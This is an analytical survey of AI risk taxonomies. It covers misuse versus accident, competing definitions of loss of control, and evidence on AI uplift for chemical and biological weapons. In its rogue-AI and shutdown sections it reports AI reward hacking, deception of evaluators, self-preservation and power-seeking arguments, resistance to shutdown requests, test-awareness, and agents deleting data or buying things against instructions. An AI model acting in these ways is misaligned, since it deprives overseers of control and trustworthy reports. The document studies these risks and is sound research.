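| Hendrycks and colleagues | Sources of risk that call for intervention | Malicious use | AI race and organisational risks |
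| Shah and colleagues | Which actor has bad intent | Misuse | No category of its own |
| Bengio and colleagues | Mechanism of harm | Malicious use | A problem for risk management |

The schemes mostly classify the group the same way but differ on the developer. In Critch and Russell's tree, the developer's classification depends on what its managers believed. If they thought a week of testing was enough to make the model safe, the case is Type 3, worse than expected. If they knew of a substantial risk and released the model anyway, it is Type 4, wilful indifference. A single company email could move the case from one type to the other, even though the plot would be identical. Type 5 is also possible because Critch and Russell discuss criminal weaponisation in broader terms.

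Whether the plot is structural also depends on the definition. By Shah and colleagues' definition it is not, because better safeguards on this one model would have stopped the group. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would still look for a structural cause, because they want to explain cases that at first look like simple misuse or accidents. If the developer had taken its full six weeks, the rival would have been under the same pressure, and the group might have found the weakness it needed in the rival's model instead. Dafoe co-wrote both papers, so the difference probably reflects the papers' purposes more than a disagreement about how the world works.

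Each classification suggests a different remedy. Classifying the case as misuse suggests stronger safeguards, better monitoring and police involvement. Classifying it as an organisational failure suggests an outside audit, which might have caught the weakness even after a single week of testing. If the race is to blame, a minimum testing period for all developers would ensure that none of them falls behind by waiting. Any of these measures might have prevented the plot, and a scheme that lists the case under only one cause makes the other remedies easier to overlook.

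### The dispute over the word "accident"

The rushed developer did not want anyone to make a chemical weapon, but its part in the plot is hard to call an accident. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI is of this kind, which he considers structural, like climate change. He writes that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He therefore expects developers who should know better to release AI systems negligently. In his view, "accident" makes the result sound unpredictable and absolves these developers of responsibility, while "misuse" suggests that someone set out to cause it.

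Several people who replied to Krueger denied that the word "accident" excuses anyone. John Wentworth associated it with industrial accidents in which nobody deals with a painfully obvious risk. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes mentioned that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. But Olivier Coutu noted that road-safety specialists are moving away from the word because it suggests that no one is at fault. Its connotations seem to vary by field, so appealing to ordinary usage is unlikely to settle the matter.

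Shah also argued that it is the word "structural" that lets people off, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that if people blame the developers, they may conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that will keep pushing them to be less careful. Their disagreement seems to be more about remedies than words, and the two views may be compatible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants assigned primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

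Byrnes defended the distinction between accident and misuse because many newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that somebody must want it to. He needed a term for cases in which the people who switched the system on did not want that. Krueger thought "unintentional" would usually be better than "accident". By the end of the exchange, Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every way advanced AI could cause extinction. He imagined a war in which each side tells its AI to win and the two systems kill everyone in the crossfire. Both systems would have done what their operators asked, and he did not think either side had necessarily misused its AI.

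Evan Murphy suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who do not feel reckless at work would conclude that the term did not apply to them, and that everyone would argue about the developers' psychology instead of examining the AI. He objected to "accident" because it sounds too minor for the end of the world. Seb Farquhar read Krueger as describing a middle category, in which the harm is negligent but unintended.

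The older scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues includes organisational risks, a category that would cover a developer cutting its testing to a week. Neither of the newer schemes has a category for failures by developers. DeepMind's "mistakes" and the International AI Safety Report's "malfunctions" are both failures of AI systems.

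## What counts as a rogue AI or a loss of control?

In 2025 an AI coding agent wiped a company's live database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. People easily regained control of the agent. Some definitions of loss of control would include this incident, while others would clearly exclude it.

A rogue AI is outside human control and pursues goals that conflict with human interests. People can also lose control of a system that has no such goals, for example because they depend on it too much to switch it off.

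### How an AI system could go rogue

Hendrycks and colleagues describe four mechanisms. Proxy gaming or goal drift could give an AI system a goal that nobody wanted, and people might then be unable to correct it because the system seeks power or deceives them.

Proxy gaming arises because developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward something similar that they can measure. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set its own boat on fire and never finished the race, but it scored more than it could have by following the course. A healthcare program that researchers examined in 2019 caused harm in a similar way. It used patients' past medical costs to estimate how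 ill they were. Because the health system spent more on white patients than on black patients with the same needs, the program picked out fewer than half of the black patients who needed extra care.

Goal drift means that a system's goals change over time. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most speculative part of their account. In one version, a means turns into an end, as when people first want money for what it buys and some come to want it for its own sake. An AI agent might similarly find that extra computing power usually comes before success, and start to seek it even when its task doesn't require it. This hypothetical example could only happen to agents that keep adapting while they work.

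Power-seeking can arise because power is useful for almost any goal. OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded the hiders only for staying hidden, but they learned to build shelters out of the objects around them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so even this trivial job gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. The example does not show that training will produce a robot that acts on this reason, and much of the disagreement about rogue AI is about whether it will.

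An AI system can earn rewards through deception when people judge it by what they see. Researchers trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged its success through a camera. The arm learned to put its hand between the lens and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A system that behaves well under observation and changes once nobody can stop it is more dangerous. Volkswagen's engine software similarly changed its behavior when tested, cutting emissions only under laboratory conditions.

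Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and several co-authors have described how such mechanisms could lead to a loss of control. Developers train models partly to imitate people and partly to maximise a reward, and Bengio and his co-authors argue that either method could produce an agent that tries to preserve itself. A model that imitates people might try to survive because people do, and a model that maximises reward might try to stay on because it collects no more reward once it is switched off. Some people might even give an agent the goal of self-preservation on purpose.

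An agent weaker than its operators would do best to hide its goal and behave well. Meanwhile, it could copy itself, break into other computers and pay or persuade people to act for it. Internet access would be enough for much of this, since a person can already run an organisation remotely. People might make a deal with the agent, as rival states do when each can destroy the other. Bengio and his co-authors expect the deal to last only until the agent can take over.

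This argument concerns what would be rational for a very capable agent determined to survive, so it depends on whether training produces such agents. How much an AI system can achieve on its own depends on its intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals and what it is able to do in the world. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but unable to act. To reduce the risk, Bengio's group therefore proposes building AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

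### Five definitions of loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared definitions of "loss of control" and found no agreed meaning. It was written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Definitions from other industries did not help. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean that somebody has lost radioactive material.

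Four of the definitions in the table come from the International AI Safety Report, the EU's code of practice, the American research organisation RAND, and a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. The fifth comes from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The last column shows how each definition applies to the deleted database.

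| Definition | Which systems? | What goes wrong? | Can people regain control? | Does the deleted database count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | General-purpose AI | Systems operate outside anyone's control | There is no clear path | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Advanced AI | Systems operate outside human control | There is no clear path | No |
| EU code of practice | General-purpose models | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Possibly | Yes, on a literal reading |
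| RAND | Autonomous, general-purpose AI | Oversight fails to constrain the system | Not stated | Only if the consequences were potentially catastrophic |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Any AI system | Any of seven failures, such as disobeying instructions | Not stated | Yes |

None of the five definitions requires a system more intelligent than people, but other writers' definitions do, and some reserve the term for superintelligence. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus gave AGI, or AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, as its example of an advanced system, which could have led readers to conclude that loss of control was a problem for some later kind of AI. The 2026 edition drops the example.

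RAND's definition is about oversight, while most of the others are about control. Oversight means being able to see and judge what a system is doing, and control means being able to change it. An engineer who watches an agent copy itself to a thousand computers and cannot stop it has oversight without control. If she could stop the agent but didn't know it was making copies, she would have control on paper but wouldn't know to use it.

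The definitions differ most on whether control must be hard to regain. The International AI Safety Report's definition excludes systems that people can easily bring back under control. The EU code's wording has no such condition, so it covers a coding agent that deletes a database because its user could not reliably direct it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition is broader still. Only the last of its seven alternatives mentions harm to humanity, and it is unclear whether that phrase limits the other six. If it doesn't, the definition also covers a chatbot that replies in French when asked for English.

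Stix and colleagues argue against reading the EU code so literally. The code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and such risks must have a significant impact on the EU market, which deleting one database does not have. Stix and colleagues also point out that none of the detailed scenarios they found in the literature describes a harm that small. The first argument is stronger, because people who write about AI catastrophes have little reason to describe deleted databases, whether or not these count as loss of control.

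### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues examined how writers describe losing control of AI. They reviewed 130 works for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. Forty of the scenarios fitted at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involved a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

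The researchers plotted the 12 scenarios on a graph by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by halting what it has already set in motion. They compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones back up.

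Both axes use economic impact as a proxy, because worse disasters tend to cost more and so do longer ones. Stix and colleagues matched each scenario to an existing estimate where they could and otherwise made a rough calculation of their own. They then converted dollars into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A loss of one dollar scores 0, a loss of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase in the loss adds about 7 points. The table applies the formula to eight of the scenarios.

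| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Loss | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals money and uses it for bribes | "Billions of dollars" in the original story | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An AI security system locks people out of US infrastructure | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
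| People shut down an automated economy they depend on | The Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| Humanity dies out (four scenarios) | World wealth, and a value placed on each life | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

Two boundaries divide the graph into three degrees. The lower one, at about $1.4 billion or a score of 62, comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if the losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe.

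- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here, as does a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without consent when its user had asked only for the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. The four extinction scenarios belong here.

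Apollo counts only the bounded and strict degrees as loss of control, although a deviation may be an early warning of something worse. The scheme lets officials discuss the wide range of outcomes between a misbehaving shopping agent and the end of humanity, which includes most of the concrete scenarios.

The graph has axes for severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both because the original scenarios rarely gave enough detail about persistence. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show a case in which severity and persistence differ. If an AI program spread to thousands of computers, did a few million dollars' worth of damage, and nobody could get rid of it, most people would call that a loss of control. Based on the dollar damage, the graph would place it with the deviations, which are supposed to be easy to contain.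 Stix and colleagues list such cases as a subject for future research.

Money is also a strange measure of the worst outcomes. One of the two figures behind the extinction estimate values a human life at $50,000, and the average of the two makes extinction only about 33 times as costly as another Great Depression. The estimates for lesser disasters are also imprecise. The infrastructure scenario could cost anywhere from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, a twentyfold range that spans only 9 points on the logarithmic scale. Stix and colleagues do not present their boundaries as exact, and they don't estimate how likely any scenario is. They also warn that extinction may be over-represented because it is unusually easy to price.

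The most serious omission is human disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to determine their own future. Stix and colleagues excluded it because of its uncertain nature, although two of their extinction scenarios come from works about disempowerment that treat extinction as one form of it. If people lived comfortably under the rule of AI systems, the economic loss might be close to zero, so the scheme would give a very low score to something that Ord's definition counts as an existential catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over power bit by bit, is missing for the same reason.

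### Misaligned or merely broken

An AI system that could cause a catastrophe will not necessarily do so. Apollo calls it a "state of vulnerability" when a system has, or could get, enough ability, resources and access to cause a loss of control. Stix and colleagues compare this state to sitting on a powder keg, and they think some kind of malfunction would have to set it off.

The malfunction could be misalignment, or it could be a "pure malfunction", a failure unrelated to the system's goals. One example comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models. When users asked about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the models explained the word "distribute" instead. The string was so rare in training that the models had never learned to use it.

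Apollo concludes from this distinction that pure malfunctions would remain even if researchers solved alignment completely, and that nobody can prove in advance that a complex system will never have one. Each new deployment is therefore "a roll of the dice". If the chance of a serious malfunction were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one would pass 50 percent in the 69th year.

This argument may link malfunction to loss of control too quickly. A misaligned agent might hide, copy itself and work against the people trying to stop it. A broken system does none of this on purpose, so people can usually find the fault or turn it off. Pure malfunctions could still do terrible damage where there is no time to react, as in a missile-warning system, but they seem much more likely to cause a bounded loss of control than a strict one.

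Loss of control probably doesn't require a malfunction either. If someone told a system to undermine human control and it did, it would be working as directed. Casper and Mindermann also include cases in which people passively give up control, and in those cases every machine may be working properly.

### Control as a feedback loop

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) looks for faults in the whole arrangement around an AI system. It uses a method from safety-critical industries that treats control as a loop. A controller, in this study a person, sends commands to a process through an actuator and gets feedback through a sensor. The controller also relies on a mental model of how the process works. People have lost control when the process no longer stays within its safety limits.

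Suppose a supervisor at a bank oversees an AI agent that approves payments. Her sensor is a dashboard and her actuator is a button that suspends the agent. Control could fail at any point in the loop:

- The bank may never have set a limit on payments, or may have dropped it after a year without trouble.
- The supervisor may believe that the agent cannot approve large transfers when it can, or that it will always behave as well as it did in testing.
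- The agent may pursue other goals and obey only the commands that don't interfere with them.
- The dashboard may run an hour late, or the command to suspend the agent may not get through.

A loop can fail even when every part of it works, either because the agent acts too fast or because people depend on it. If the agent approves 50 payments a second and the supervisor needs two minutes to notice a problem and press the button, 6,000 payments go out before the agent stops. The supervisor may also see the problem but leave the agent running because the bank can no longer process payments without it.

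In most of these cases the agent isn't rogue, and better alignment would not have helped. This is the study's main addition to Apollo's account, which attributes every loss of control to a malfunction in the AI system. The study also explains why the moment of loss can be hard to identify, which Stix and colleagues call a "creeping problem". Safety controls often decay while nothing goes wrong. Staff become complacent, and their understanding of the system becomes outdated. Eventually an event exposes several weaknesses at once. If investigators address only that event, the other weaknesses remain, so Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal check whenever somebody changes the system.

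The study covers only one person or team controlling one system during normal operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents and systems that modify themselves, which are two of the situations that worry people most. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether the method would work for AI more capable than people. They found it straightforward to apply to an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in online chats. This is weak evidence that the method would catch faults that others miss, because its own designers ran the trial and the system was imaginary.

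### Do current models resist control?

A model could escape control only if it had certain abilities and some tendency to use them. Casper and Mindermann list the abilities as acting and planning independently, evading oversight, persuading people, obtaining money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks and doing AI research. They report growing evidence for all of them. New models abruptly raised the number of security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. Some existing agents earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, and Casper and Mindermann report credible fears among scientists that such agents could soon spread online like an invasive species.

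In July 2026 they nevertheless judged that current AI abilities were insufficient for a loss of control. They cite the International AI Safety Report for this, so the judgement rests on evidence from earlier models, and more advanced ones have been released since. They describe the experiments so far as early evidence about single abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself.

Apart from real incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, much of the evidence about models' tendencies comes from shutdown tests. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to request each new problem. Partway through, the researchers told the models that the next request would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

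*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that predicting a catastrophe requires a much stronger claim. It finds that, except for one model, most of the experiment's results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Clearer instructions also weakened the effect, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models behave when they understand both the request and the reason for it. Resistance may not always be bad, either. Barrett and colleagues describe an AI system that ignores a command because obeying would make the system around it unsafe.

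On the sceptical reading, a model that resists shutdown may simply be putting its assigned task first. This is not fully reassuring, because Russell's coffee robot is also only trying to finish its job, and it resists without any fear of death. The effect of clearer instructions is more encouraging, because developers can work on the problem if a plain explanation is enough to make models stop. The sceptical case becomes much weaker if models still resist under clear instructions.

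*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of situations. It took 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections of software work and inserted a shutdown request at ten sampled points in six scenarios, for up to 3,000 tests per model on each collection. Resistance varied a lot among the seven models and reached 11.7 percent for Qwen 3.8 27B, a model anyone can download, on the Terminal-Bench 2 collection. No model complied fully in every scenario.

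Even this model did not resist in 88 percent of cases, but low rates of resistance matter when people run many agents. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a company that stops 10,000 agents a day would meet resistance from ten of them.

Refusing a shutdown request also falls far short of escaping control. Biyani and colleagues put the request in the text the agent was reading and recorded its response, but they did not test whether an engineer could have cut the power. In feedback-loop terms, a request is an actuator that works only if the AI system cooperates, and a sensible operator would have another one. A model that ignores the request may fail the EU code's standard of reliable shutdown, but it remains under control by the International AI Safety Report's definition as long as somebody can switch it off from outside.

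Models' ability to recognise tests makes all such results harder to interpret. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in an evaluation. Apollo therefore concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may treat an artificial scenario as a game and behave worse. Biyani and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by using ordinary programming work, although a sudden request to shut down mid-task may itself look like a test.

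## What does CBRNE cover, and what can AI add?

American criminal law counts bombs as weapons of mass destruction, along with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. In 2015, for example, a US jury convicted Dzhokhar Tsarnaev of using a weapon of mass destruction after he and his brother set off two home-made bombs at the Boston Marathon, killing three people. Many lists of catastrophic AI risks, however, leave out bombs.

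The lists classify these weapons mainly under misuse, so the concern is uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it.

### How five kinds of weapon came to share a label

The first four CBRNE categories have been grouped together since at least 1948, when a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon of similar power. Cold War armies trained for "NBC" attacks. Military and emergency planners later switched to CBRN, and some added the E for explosives.

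The five kinds of weapon differ widely, and the reason for grouping them was largely practical. Firefighters who arrive at an explosion cannot know at first whether the bomb also spread something poisonous or radioactive, so it makes sense to train and equip them for all five at once.

| Weapon | Possible death toll | Materials | State control | Ease of detecting an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
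| Chemical | A few to thousands | Often have ordinary industrial uses | Global ban with inspections | Victims usually fall ill quickly |
| Biological | A few to millions, if the disease spreads | Overlap with those of medical research | Global ban without an inspectorate | May take days, until people fall ill |
| Radiological | Usually few, though contamination can be costly | Also used in hospitals and industry | Licensing, but no treaty specific to these weapons | Easy with instruments, impossible without |
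| Nuclear | Tens of thousands to millions | Very scarce, and made by large industries | Tightest, with international inspections | Immediate |
| Explosive | A few to hundreds, rarely more | Common in mining and construction | Licensing, which varies by country | Immediate |

AI mainly supplies knowledge and planning, so it matters most where attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge. A terrorist who wants a nuclear weapon mainly lacks fissile material, which a chatbot can't provide. AI adds less to the threat from explosives because attackers have long managed without it, and the death toll is usually limited. Biological weapons could kill a very large number of people, and their materials are harder to police than nuclear ones, so protection depends more on attackers' lack of expertise.

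### Why some lists name five weapons and others two

The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots' answers in 12 hazard categories. One of them, "indiscriminate weapons", covers CBRNE, including explosives. Judging by the category's name, explosives are included because a bomb also kills bystanders. Including them suits a test that grades single answers, because instructions for making a bomb are a bad answer however many people the bomb would kill.

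The EU's code of practice lists CBRN risks but leaves out explosives, without explaining why. Most bombings are probably too small, and depend too little on a frontier model, to count as a systemic risk in the EU's sense. Companies that follow the code must also look for other serious risks to public safety, so it could still apply to an unusual explosives risk.

Bengio and colleagues narrow the list further, with a chapter on only biological and chemical risks. Their focus on emerging risks partly explains this choice. They write that advances in AI's scientific abilities have heightened concern about biological weapons in particular.

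Anthropic made a similar change. In its policy changelog (Anthropic, 2026), the entries for 2024 and 2025 refer to CBRN weapons, while the entry for May 2026 refers to chemical and biological weapons and includes no explanation. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps the narrower focus.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets criteria for which capabilities the company tracks, including whether it can measure the risk and whether AI makes that risk substantially worse than before. The company tracks biological and chemical capabilities. It places nuclear and radiological ones among its "research categories", which could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria.

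A company may address a weapon even if its list of catastrophic risks omits it. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which describes people the company caught misusing its models, has separate headings for biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons.

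*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes an April 2026 meeting at Asilomar, California, where more than 100 experts discussed AI's effects on both nuclear and biological weapons. Some of the nuclear danger is structural, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of surveillance that threatens a state's missiles, and testing whether a chatbot helps terrorists would not detect it.

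### Who gets help, and with what

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two threat models. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's documents, an AI model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help such people make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which could be worse than any existing weapon and would probably require a well-funded group of experts.

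Help for novices matters because they far outnumber trained people. To use invented numbers, suppose that one in 1,000 people who want to commit mass murder has the right training. If AI made each of the other 999 a tenth as likely to succeed as the trained person, the expected number of successes would rise about a hundredfold. This is why developers worry about helping even users who would still usually fail.

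AI help for experts raises the amount of harm a single attack could do. Anthropic assumes that a well-resourced group could already make a known weapon, so AI mainly improves its chances of making novel ones. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, mostly rejects this distinction. He thinks making a weapon much easier to produce matters even for people who could have produced it anyway.

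The known cases fit his concern better than the usual picture of a lone amateur. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support weapons development. Their research may have been legitimate, because work on a defence can look much like work on a weapon. The cases may also reflect who is easiest to detect as much as who is dangerous, since a scientist's detailed questions probably stand out more than a beginner's vague ones.

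Researchers also distinguish information from hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge. A cookery book tells a beginner what to do but not how the dough should feel. AI might help with some of this tacit knowledge. The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical laboratory problems that were meant to be hard to answer from books. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent on the test. A high score does not show whether somebody with no experience could carry out the model's advice.

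Biological design tools raise different concerns from chatbots. Scientists use these models, which are trained on biological data, to predict or design molecules. In a 2023 paper, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that chatbots mainly make existing capabilities available to more people, while design tools could increase the maximum harm that already skilled people can cause. The two may become harder to separate as chatbots learn to operate design tools for their users. Raman and colleagues warn that company frameworks, by concentrating on advanced capabilities, can neglect how frontier models might be combined with smaller, specialised tools.

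In September 2025, Chin found no credible claims that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons, which would be the most extreme version of this risk. Models have improved a great deal since then.

### What the uplift studies found

An uplift study compares people given access to AI with people who have only the internet. Two early ones from January 2024 are RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* and OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Anthropic ran a smaller trial in 2025 before it released Claude Opus 4. Two larger studies followed in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested people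 on work they could do at a computer.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 12 teams of about three people | Plan a fictional attack | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Answer written questions | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
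| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Write a plan | Average score of 63 percent, against 25 percent |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2 percent finished the main workflow, against 6.6 percent |
| Zhang, 2026 | Novices | Eight sets of computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |

The two studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models far weaker than today's. They were also small. RAND compared only 12 teams, each given up to seven weeks, so it could have detected only a very large effect. OpenAI's participants did slightly better with GPT-4, but the gain could have been due to chance, so the company treated the result as a reason for more research.

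In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on their written plans as those without it. The groups were small, however, and a written plan is only the first step in an attack.

The Active Site trial tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, the stage after planning. The organisers randomly assigned novices to an AI group or an internet group and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks were a harmless stand-in for more dangerous work. The organisers registered the trial before it began and the statistical plan before they knew which group was which, so it would be hard to choose an analysis afterwards that gives a preferred result. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over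 the design.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the main workflow, as did five of the 76 without it. With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, so that ten people finished instead of five, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

Other measures slightly favored AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. On one task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it. A pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely.

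Anthropic cites an uplift of 1.42 times from a study of 2025 models, which Zvi finds fairly reassuring. He would worry about a tenfold acceleration, and worries most about AI that lets people do what they otherwise could not do at all. But small gains can compound over a series of steps. If a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 60 percent chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is about 8 percent. If AI raises each chance to 80 percent, or 1.33 times as high, the overall chance rises to 33 percent, more than four times as high. The Active Site trial found no increase that large, but it was too small to rule one out.

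Zhang found a much larger effect for tasks done on a computer. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). The study also had scores for four of the task sets from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

AI models working alone often did better than novices working with AI, which suggests that the novices failed to get the best out of the models or did not trust good answers. In the laboratory, however, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, their analysis of the Active Site trial transcripts for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only thing that held participants back.

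Both findings may arise because beginners have trouble telling good advice from bad. An expert can discard a wrong answer and use a right one, so a model's errors protect the public much less from trained scientists than from novices. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, and they show a newer model choosing correctly where an older one had chosen wrongly. Better advice would not necessarily have let the participants finish, but the low completion rate in 2025 is now weaker evidence of what a novice could do with a current model.

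### How much do skill and materials still protect people?

People who doubt that AI makes biological attacks much more likely often point out that such attacks take practical skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its attempts at biological attacks killed nobody. They argue that if a group like that failed, a beginner with a chatbot has little chance.

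In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four other SecureBio scientists say they think biosecurity professionals rely too much on this argument. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they contend that "tacit knowledge" lumps together many kinds of know-how, and that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills that a student could learn, not an expert's judgement.

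The Active Site trial provides evidence for both sides. More than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded at one of the tasks, so inexperience is a weak barrier to some laboratory work. But about 94 percent of the participants failed to finish the main workflow after eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. An attacker would also have to provide the laboratory, but could keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

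In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work and built a bomb years before chatbots could have helped him. The case shows that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills without the usual training.

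A successful bombing is weaker evidence about biological weapons. Explosives, the E in CBRNE, are a much older and more widely practised technology, and success with chemistry may not carry over to living organisms. A single success is also poor evidence of the odds, because investigators study the man whose bomb exploded, but nobody counts the people who tried something similar and gave up. Aum Shinrikyo's failure is also a single case, so the same objection applies.

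Even if AI removed the need for skill, an attacker would still need physical materials and somewhere to work. Controls on these protect against attackers whether they learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a university course. They protect less against scientists who already have laboratory access, which is another reason the dispute over novices doesn't cover all of the risk.

### When developers cannot rule out a danger

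Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, while this dispute continued, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google reported in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for CBRN risks.

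These decisions built in a margin of safety. A company that announces "we could not rule it out" is describing the limits of its tests. The statement doesn't mean that anyone has seen a novice succeed.

The evidence of danger has since grown stronger. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. The model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic still called the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible", because it expected filters, access controls and other safeguards to stop most misuse.

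### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

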